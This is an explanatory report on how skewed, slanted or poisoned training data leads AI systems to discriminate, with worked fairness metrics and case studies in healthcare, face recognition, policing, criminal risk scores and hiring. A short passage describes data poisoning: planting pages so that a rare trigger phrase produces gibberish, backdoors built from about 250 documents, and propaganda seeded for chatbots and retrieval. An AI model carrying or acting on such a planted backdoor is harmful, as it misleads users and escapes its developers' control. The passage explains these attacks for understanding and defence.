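# Skewed and manipulated data in AI systems: discrimination, opacity, economic harm and loss of trust

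## How faulty data can lead to harm

Developers build most artificial intelligence (AI) systems from recorded data, such as past decisions, medical and financial files, photographs and text copied from the web. Faults in those records can carry over into the system, and then into the decisions that banks, employers and public agencies make about people. In the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation's *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018), the Swedish government gave an early official warning that biased or manipulated data, lack of transparency, misuse and hostile use may have unintended consequences and lead to discrimination, loss of trust, financial damage and effects on how democracy functions.

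The Swedish original, the government's *Nationell inriktning för artificiell intelligens*, differs a little from the English. Its word for "biased" is *vinklade*, literally "angled", which Swedes also use to describe one-sided news reporting. It also refers to *minskad tillit*, or reduced trust, which is milder than lost trust. Neither version gives an example of these harms occurring. The warnings remain in the Government Offices of Sweden's *Sweden's AI Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2018 document. *Sweden's AI Strategy* calls for active work against bias, discrimination and misleading information, and says the government takes AI-generated disinformation seriously.

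The 2018 warning links four causes to four effects, but some of these links are much more plausible than others. Skewed records can lead to discrimination fairly directly. Lack of transparency makes wrong decisions harder to find and correct, so it matters mostly in combination with some other fault. Hostile use does not require faulty data, since a fraudster can do plenty of damage with a model that works as its maker intended. The warning is also a very weak claim, because the word "may" requires only that harm be possible. A more useful test is whether people were worse off than they would have been with better data or no AI system, bearing in mind that the officials and recruiters whom these systems assist or replace also make biased decisions.

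### How a model learns from records

A model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights. To train one to sort job applications, say, a developer gathers past applications and attaches to each a label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict. The label might be whether the firm hired the person. The training program feeds in an application, compares the model's prediction with the label, and shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. It then does the same for the other applications, usually many times over. In symbols, training looks for the weights *w* that minimise the average error

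(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; w)),

where xᵢ is what the record holds about person i, yᵢ is the label, f is the model's prediction and L is the penalty for a miss. Unless the developer adds a term for it, nothing in that expression refers to fairness, or to whether the past decisions were any good. Any regularity that lowers the error will do.

A model can become slightly more accurate by reproducing past discrimination. Suppose a firm received applications from 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, and hired 30 of the men and 15 of the women. A model that gives everyone the overall hiring rate, 0.225, has an average squared error of 0.174. Giving men 0.30 and women 0.15 lowers the error by about 3 per cent, to 0.169, but every woman then gets half the score of an equally qualified man. Deleting the entry for sex may not help much, because other entries can reveal it.

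Bano and Zowghi (2026), two researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, stress that people make the important choices before training begins, when they decide what data to collect, how to label it and whose experience counts. Where a society has linked leadership with men, or innovation with youth, a model trained on its records will learn the link and repeat it at a larger scale. The same process makes the technology useful, since a model that finds tumours in scans also works by exploiting whatever patterns in its data lower its error.

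A hiring model of this kind scores people, whereas a language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text. Its basic training task is to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of writing, with the actual next word or fragment serving as the label. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. What it writes on a subject therefore depends heavily on what people had already written about it, and how often. Sweden's current policy relies on this dependence. The Government Offices of Sweden argue that adapting language models with Swedish material will give values and language use in Sweden more influence over what the models produce. In practice the two kinds of model overlap, since an employer can ask a language model to rank applicants.

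A chatbot can also work by retrieval, fetching web pages or documents when someone asks a question and answering from those. A falsehood on a web page can reach an answer as soon as the search finds the page, and it usually stops doing so once the page drops out of the results. A falsehood that a model picks up in training is spread through its weights, so there is no single entry to delete, and it can persist until the developer retrains or corrects the model. To tamper with training, an attacker has to get material into the training set and wait for the next model, but tampering with retrieval may only require publishing a page that ranks well.

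### Skewed, slanted and poisoned data

According to the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation, data can be faulty because of registration errors or systematic errors, intentional or not, in collection, choice of sources or labelling. Sorting these errors by cause helps in tracing harm, because the remedies differ.

Skewed data differ systematically from what the decision needs, whether or not anyone intended it. A skin-cancer detector trained mostly on photographs of pale skin, for example, will probably miss more cancers on dark skin. Better sampling would help in that case, but it would not help if a company's hiring records were complete and accurate and reflected its managers' preference for men. *ECHO* (2025), a paper on anticipating harms from AI, calls this problem historical bias and notes that even flawless sampling cannot remove an inequality that was present in the practice being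 recorded.

Slanted text favours one side because of who controls what people write and publish. If a government censors the press, most of the news in the country's language may follow the official line. A model trained on that news is likely to repeat the line to people who ask in that language, even if the censors never thought about language models.

Poisoned data are training data that someone plants or alters on purpose to change how a model behaves. An attacker might publish pages in which gibberish always follows a rare phrase, so that a model trained on them produces gibberish whenever the phrase appears. A hidden behaviour that appears only on such a trigger is called a backdoor, and researchers have created one with as few as 250 planted documents. Poisoned data and slanted text can overlap. A state that floods the web with propaganda, partly for human readers and partly in the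 hope that chatbots will repeat it, is arguably producing both.

### Measuring unequal treatment

Four terms recur in almost every dispute about whether a system treats groups unequally. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of a group that receives the favourable decision | 60 of 200 men get an interview: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%. 21 of 100 women do: 21 ÷ 100 = 21% |
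| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70 |
| Disparate impact | US legal term for a neutral rule that falls harder on a protected group | 0.70 is below 0.80, so the employer may have to justify the rule |
| False positive rate | The share of people without the trait in question whom the system flags anyway | 495 of 9,900 honest claimants flagged as fraudsters: 495 ÷ 9,900 = 5% |

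The threshold of 0.8 comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four US federal agencies adopted jointly. Under this "four-fifths rule", enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. For example, if 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women are selected, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

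The impact ratio can miss disparities. It depends on which outcome one counts. If a test passes 98 per cent of younger applicants and 90 per cent of older ones, the ratio is a seemingly acceptable 0.92, although the older applicants fail five times as often. The ratio can also hide disparities where groups overlap, a problem that Bano and Zowghi raise about testing each identity separately. Suppose each of four groups has 100 applicants, and a system selects 30 younger men, 50 older men, 50 younger women and 30 older women. Men and women then have the same selection rate, 40 per cent, and so do younger and older people, but older women have an impact ratio of 0.6 against older men. Under the Uniform Guidelines, agencies usually look at the hiring process as a whole and leave its parts alone if the total shows no adverse impact, so a skewed AI screening tool can go unnoticed when later interviews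 happen to offset its effect.

A low ratio is only the start of the argument for disparate impact, which is a legal conclusion. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), an employer can be liable, whatever its intent, for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately affects a protected group and lacks a legitimate business justification. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into civil rights law. European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Much of the dispute is over the justification. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these rules, argued that the question to ask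 about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

The current US administration rejects the disparate-impact doctrine. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on it unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under the department's opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The person complaining must show that the specific practice directly caused the gap and name an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. That would be hard for someone rejected by software they cannot inspect. The opinion does not bind the courts, and Bloomberg Government reported that lawyers think it cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. The EEOC has also moved to drop the 1978 guidelines. Law360 reported in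 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected that final action would come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, and that it would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Anyone with the numbers can still do the four-fifths calculation, whatever its standing in federal enforcement.

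People often misread false positive rates. Even a low rate can mean that most of the people a system flags did nothing wrong. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 100 of them are cheating. A system flags 80 of the cheats and 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest claimants, which is 495 people. Of the 575 people flagged, 86 per cent did nothing wrong. If the false positive rate is 4 per cent for citizens and 8 per cent for immigrants, an honest immigrant is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest citizen, even if the system's overall accuracy looks acceptable.

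### From data to harm, and the evidence for each step

Faulty data harms someone only if several things happen in turn. The fault has to get into the model, or into its answer through retrieval. The model's output then has to change a decision or what somebody believes, and that change has to leave a person worse off. For trust to fall as a result, people have to discover the fault or at least suspect it. This sequence can stop at any point. For example, a caseworker may overrule a bad score, or a rejected applicant may find an equally good job the following week. An error that nobody discovers can do harm without reducing trust, and trust can also fall after alarming news about systems that worked properly.

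Harm can also arise later in a system's development or use, even when the data are sound, so an unequal outcome does not by itself show that the data are faulty. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces harmful bias to different points in this process. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applies the framework to software that identifies people by voice and counts seven sources of bias, three in generating the data and four in building, testing and using the model. For example, a developer may fit a single model to groups that need separate treatment. An organisation may also use a model for a purpose its makers never planned. *ECHO* identifies a common case of this, in which a tool meant to assist a person ends up making the decision alone.

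Evidence of these harms comes in three grades. One is laboratory evidence, which shows an effect in an experiment. In a 2025 study, Bano and Zowghi tested OpenAI's GPT-4, since retired, and Microsoft Copilot in a simulated recruitment exercise with 300 candidate profiles for four job roles. Both models favoured male profiles, especially for senior posts. Like audits in which researchers submit matched résumés under different names, the exercise showed how models behave under test, and no real applicant lost a job because of it.

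Bano and Zowghi also manually reviewed reported incidents from AI systems in real use and found that almost half involved a diversity or inclusion issue, most prominently discrimination by race, gender or age. Because this share covers only reported incidents, it does not show how many AI systems discriminate. It could also overstate or understate how common these issues are among AI failures in general, depending on which failures people report.

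Harm evidence measures damage to people, such as lost pay, benefits an agency wrongly took back, or treatment that came too late. It is the hardest of the three grades to get because it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The grades describe how close the evidence comes to people's lives, not its quality. A careful experiment can settle a question of cause better than messy records from a live system, because the experimenter changes one thing at a time, but it cannot establish how often the effect occurs outside the experiment. In hiring, Burrows warns that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. These applicants have little evidence to show that they lost the job because of the tool rather than the competition.

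## How skewed data produces unequal decisions

### Copying past decisions

One case of a computer program learning to discriminate predates modern machine learning. In the late 1970s a doctor at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the initial screening of about 2,000 applications a year. He adjusted its weights until its gradings matched the human selectors' in 90 to 95 per cent of cases, and from 1982 the school used it to decide who got an interview. The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and it gave lower scores to women and people with non-European names. Lowry and Macpherson reported in *A Blot on the Profession* (1988) that as many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race.

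The St George's admissions program copied the selectors' preferences, so better records would not have made it fairer. The school also admitted more students with non-European names than most London medical schools did, so human selectors elsewhere may well have discriminated more. But investigators could read the program's weights, which they could not do with a selection panel.

### Proxies for a deleted trait

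When a developer deletes race or sex from the records, the remaining gap between groups depends on how well the other entries reveal the trait. Suppose a lender's staff used to approve 60 per cent of applicants from group A and 30 per cent from group B, although the two groups were equally creditworthy. Each group has 1,000 applicants. In group A, 800 live in the north of the city and 200 in the south, and in group B these numbers are reversed. A model trained on these decisions using only the applicants' district learns an approval rate of 54 per cent for the north, which is (800 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.3) ÷ 1,000, and 36 per cent for the south. Group A then gets an average score of 50.4 per cent and group B 39.6 per cent, so 36 per cent of the original gap remains. If the model also uses a second, equally informative clue, such as surname, and the two clues are independent within each group, 53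 per cent remains. With enough weak clues, a model can reproduce nearly all of the original gap.

Sometimes people cannot see the proxy. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models that could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which radiologists cannot do. A model that can infer race does not have to use it, but training will push it to do so if that lowers its error on the labels. Deleting every proxy would also remove useful information. A postcode, for example, may reveal ethnicity but also help a home insurer estimate the risk of flooding.

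### A label that measures the wrong thing

A model can treat groups unequally even if its predictions are perfect and the records contain no biased decisions. Suppose a health programme is meant to help the people in greatest need, but has records only of what each person's care cost. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, need is spread evenly from 0 to 100. In group A, cost equals need. In group B, care costs 30 per cent less at the same level of need, perhaps because members find it harder to get to a doctor. The programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above 63.

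In group A, the programme admits everyone with a need above 63, or 370 people. In group B, it admits only those with a need above 63 ÷ 0.7 = 90, or 100 people. Filling the same 470 places by need would admit everyone above 76.5, or 235 people from each group. Using cost as the label therefore moves 135 places from sicker people in group B to healthier people in group A. Comparing predicted with actual costs would show no error in either group.

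*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents this fault in a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered roughly 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had access to the program's inputs, its scores, the label its makers had chosen, and data on the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. Their data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The program did not use race. It predicted the next year's medical spending, and the hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile.

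At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score. Yet the program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The gap in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. All of these patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors and how doctors treated Black patients.

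Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no program could know in advance, so the much-quoted 46.5 per cent overstates what a better program could have done. The researchers also trained their own models, which give a more realistic estimate. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, against 16.5 per cent for the first.

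Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores.

When the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. News reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and New York regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that it did not discriminate. The study provides strong evidence from a system in use and identifies the cause unusually clearly, but it did not measure how much sicker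 patients became because they missed out on extra care.

### Groups missing from the data

Training minimises average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose group A supplies 95 per cent of the examples and group B supplies 5 per cent, and the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time for both. A change that cuts group A's error rate to 9 per cent but doubles group B's to 20 per cent lowers the average to 9.55 per cent, so training will favour it.

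Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers. It learns to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. If its training data includes few Black women, it learns less about what distinguishes one Black woman from another. It may then produce lists for two different women that are similar enough to count as a match.

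*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start measuring such gaps in face matching. In December 2019 NIST reported that, with many programs, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. Most programs made many false matches between East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*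 that disparities persisted in NIST's September 2026 results.

In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that police use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, comparing pictures from sources such as security cameras and phones with about 19 million custody photographs. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, either police cadets or people from acting and extras agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers from each of six groups. The right person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false. The software scores each possible match for similarity and returns those above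 a threshold that the police choose.

| Group | False matches, threshold 0.8 | False matches, threshold 0.7 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |

At 0.8, the software found the right person in 99 per cent of the searches where that was possible, with little difference between groups. At 0.9, it made no false matches, but it found Asian people most often, then White people, then Black people. At 0.8, false match rates were 2.2 to 5.2 per cent for people under 42, compared with 0.1 per cent for people over 42.

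Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. That ratio is very imprecise, because the White women's rate of 0.1 per cent has a standard error of the same size, but the gap is certainly real. At a setting of 0.7, the ratio is about five.

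A false match may make a suspect of someone in the database. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person the police are looking for, so who the police search for strongly affects which groups are at risk. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if searches followed national arrest figures. Black women then made up 1 per cent of the people searched for, but 9 per cent of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. Their share of the wrong candidates would be different in practice, because a real custody database does not hold equal numbers from each group.

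The laboratory measured the gap but did not explain it, so the test can't confirm that missing training photographs were to blame. The gap was clearly avoidable. On a similar set of pictures, a rival program used by two British forces showed no variation between groups in this kind of search, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. The replacement the Home Office has bought from another company, Idemia, can also run at settings with no significant variation. The version the police were using dated from 2020, and its maker had updated the program several times since.

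Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey found that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. So either most of the lost leads were false, or blurred camera stills score much lower than good photographs. It is hard to say which without following up the leads.

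There is less evidence of harm. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog summary of the Guardian's coverage, the police inspectorate found in 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) describes wrongful arrests in Florida after officers treated possible matches as sufficient grounds. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office said the British government would legislate for specific powers and a new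 independent oversight body.

### Feedback loops in policing

A model's output can also create gaps in the data it later uses. Predictive policing software uses crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers record the offences they come across, so districts without patrols produce few records, and the software then predicts little crime there.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded offences in one and 40 in the other. In each round, the force sends out 100 patrols, each with an even chance of recording an offence. If it divides them in proportion to the records, they add about 30 offences to the first district's total and 20 to the second's. The first district still has 60 per cent of recorded offences, so the forecast appears to have been right. If the force instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded offences, the first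 district's share rises to about 73 per cent after one round and 80 per cent after two.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac simulated predictive policing of drug offences in Oakland, California. They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, then a leading vendor, on the city's police records and compared its suggestions with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was similar across races, but the software would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them, its crime forecasts for those places rose further.

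In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled the loop as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. The force draws a ball, patrols that district, and adds another ball of the same colour if it finds a crime. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its colour eventually fills nearly all of the urn, and the district gets nearly all the patrols. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the effect but does not remove it. The paper proposes giving a discovered crime less weight the more often police visit the district, so that the records approach the true crime rates.

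The field evidence for a runaway loop is weaker than the theory. In Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) ran a randomised trial in which officers patrolled from PredPol's maps on some days and from human analysts' maps on others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* reports no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests. Two of its authors had co-founded PredPol. More fundamentally, the analysts worked from the same police records, so both kinds of map could have had the same skew. The trial also dealt with burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves, whereas the Oakland simulation used drug offences, which police mostly discover. In 2021 the news site The Markup analysed millions of PredPol predictions and found that they fell more heavily on Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A loop could produce this pattern, but so could higher rates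 of these crimes in those neighbourhoods. Neither study followed a force's records over time to see whether the software changed them. The evidence for a runaway loop therefore still comes from simulations, and the loop is most plausible for offences that police find by looking. It could also arise with, for example, welfare fraud models, if an agency investigates only the people its model flags.

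### Why error rates cannot all be equal

Crime records are also central to the best-known dispute about fairness in AI, which concerns COMPAS, a questionnaire-based score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of White defendants as low risk.

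Northpointe, the vendor, replied that its scores meant the same thing for everyone. Among defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of White defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures are correct, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why they occur together.

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p, the base rate, will reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For each person correctly flagged there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly flagged. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

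FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ unless it predicts perfectly. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3, in a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50 per cent, the score correctly flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 233 of the other 500 people, or 47 per cent. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 30 per cent, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700 people, or 20 per cent. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 20 per cent at the same PPV, the score would have to miss 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders.

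In Broward County the recorded base rates were 51 per cent for Black and 39 per cent for White defendants. Putting these and the other COMPAS figures into the formula gives false positive rates of 44 and 23 per cent, almost exactly what ProPublica found. Such differences in base rates are common. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) cites a youth justice tool in Virginia with base rates of 33.0 per cent for Black and 19.9 per cent for White youths, and says race itself is probably not the cause.

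The formula does not show whether ProPublica or Northpointe was right. ProPublica's measure matters to defendants who would not have reoffended. Among them, Black defendants were about twice as likely to get a damaging score. Northpointe's measure matters to judges, who would be misled if the same score implied different risks for different groups. Defenders of Northpointe's position add that a group's false positive rate depends on how its members' risks are distributed, so the rate can differ between groups even when the score reflects each person's actual risk.

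That argument assumes that the records measure actual risk. COMPAS has the label problem too, because it counts a new criminal charge as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are partly a product of policing, and equal PPV for arrests can hide unequal PPV for crimes. Longer police records also feed into the score itself. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) looked at COMPAS predictions of violent reoffending and found that Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as White defendants, but 2.9 times the false positive rate (14.2 against 4.9 per cent). The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to heavier policing. The paper also projects that at a base rate of 3 per cent, which is realistic for violence before trial, only 12 per cent of the people flagged would be rearrested for violence.

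### What correction achieves and costs

Developers can correct the data, the model or the decision rule. Changing the label worked well in the hospital case, though the model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Adding data helps when a group is missing. Raji and Buolamwini, in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), retested the companies named in *Gender Shades* and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, presumably in part because the companies had been publicly embarrassed.

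Another method adds a penalty during training, so that the program minimises average error plus λ times the gap between groups, where the developer sets λ. Some vendors, including the hiring-test company pymetrics, adjust a model until it passes the four-fifths rule. Whether such methods reduce accuracy, as people usually say they do, depends on the labels. In the earlier example of a firm that favoured men over equally qualified women, a model that gives everyone the same score has a slightly larger error only because it matches the firm's biased decisions less closely, and the equal score is a better measure of who was qualified.

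Equalising false positive rates has real drawbacks where the labels are sound. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated that doing so in Broward County while detaining the same number of people would increase violent crime by released defendants by about 7 per cent. It would also require stricter cut-offs for one race than for another, which many people consider discriminatory in itself and which US law forbids for employment tests. The estimate has the same weakness as the base rates because it also relies on arrest records.

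These harms have to be compared with those of human decisions made without a model. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on bail cases in New York City. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that cases reach strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. In their simulation, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime. In either case, it could also have reduced racial disparities. By these estimates, refusing to use an imperfect model could well be more discriminatory than using it.

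However, courts rarely let a model make the decision. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), studied Virginia after it gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Judges did respond to the scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were still lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as high risk, because they considered young people less to blame.

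## Discrimination measured in hiring systems

Outsiders have rarely been able to measure how hiring software treats people because employers and software vendors own the records. In 2026 researchers published analyses of two large sets of these records, one from an American vendor and one from a public employment agency in Barcelona. Most other evidence comes from experiments with invented applicants or from undecided lawsuits.

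### Screening by computer game

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that adjusts its models until they pass the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics gave the researchers the data but could not veto what they published.

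Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 people already doing the job from that of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average it turned down 41.8 per cent of applications. A typical position attracted about 2,400 applications, so recruiters probably never looked at most of those the model turned down.

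The label here is whether a person belongs to a set of staff the employer picks. Even an employer that picks its best performers can choose only from people it has already hired. If its recruiters favoured one group, and members of that group tend to play the games a little differently, the model can reproduce that preference without using names or photographs. This is only one possible explanation for the gaps the study found, because it did not trace their cause.

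Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar totals and reported nothing that would attract legal scrutiny. But the US guidelines apply the test to each job, and one job can fail it even when the total passes, as in this invented example.

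| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Job Y | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 |

The Black applicants whom job X turned down gain nothing from job Y's generosity to other people.

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was larger than chance would normally produce. Their test statistic is

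z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. For job X, z is 0.15 ÷ 0.070, or about 2.1, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96. Among hundreds of positions, some would exceed it by luck, so the researchers added a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 per cent.

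With the correction, 82 of 772 positions (10.6 per cent) showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 47 of 883 for Asian applicants and 4 of 877 for White applicants. Without it, 17.6 per cent of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The affected positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended every group at those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

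Very few positions showed adverse impact on women as a whole. But when the researchers split applicants by both race and gender, 44 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This comparison is somewhat stricter, because the top group's rate tends to rise with the number of groups.

About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated theirs. They expect that they undercounted the problem. This must be true of the number of people affected, but their estimate of the share of positions affected could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race fare differently from those who don't.

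The results cast doubt on whether a vendor can remove bias before a model goes into use. The vendor pymetrics tried to do this for every model, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this practice for the seven models they inspected. A model that passes testing can still fail later, because applicants for a particular job may differ from the people in the test sample.

The study has no data on how well anyone did the job, so it can't show whether the games picked better workers. Adverse impact alone does not make a test unlawful, and the four-fifths rule applies in the United States, while many applicants were elsewhere. The study also doesn't show that human recruiters would have been fairer. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 invented applications to large companies, and Bommasani and colleagues cite the experiment's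 finding that 7 per cent of jobs discriminated against distinctively Black names. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank pymetrics against human recruiters.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers buy from one vendor, its models may reject the same person everywhere. Of the 522 people in the pymetrics data who applied to exactly ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent, or about 21 people, for all ten. Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, a larger group that gives a firmer figure, the models rejected 10 per cent for all four. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, that figure would be about 3 per cent. This calculation is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but the researchers used each position's own rate and still found more people rejected everywhere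 than chance would produce, regardless of how many applications they made.

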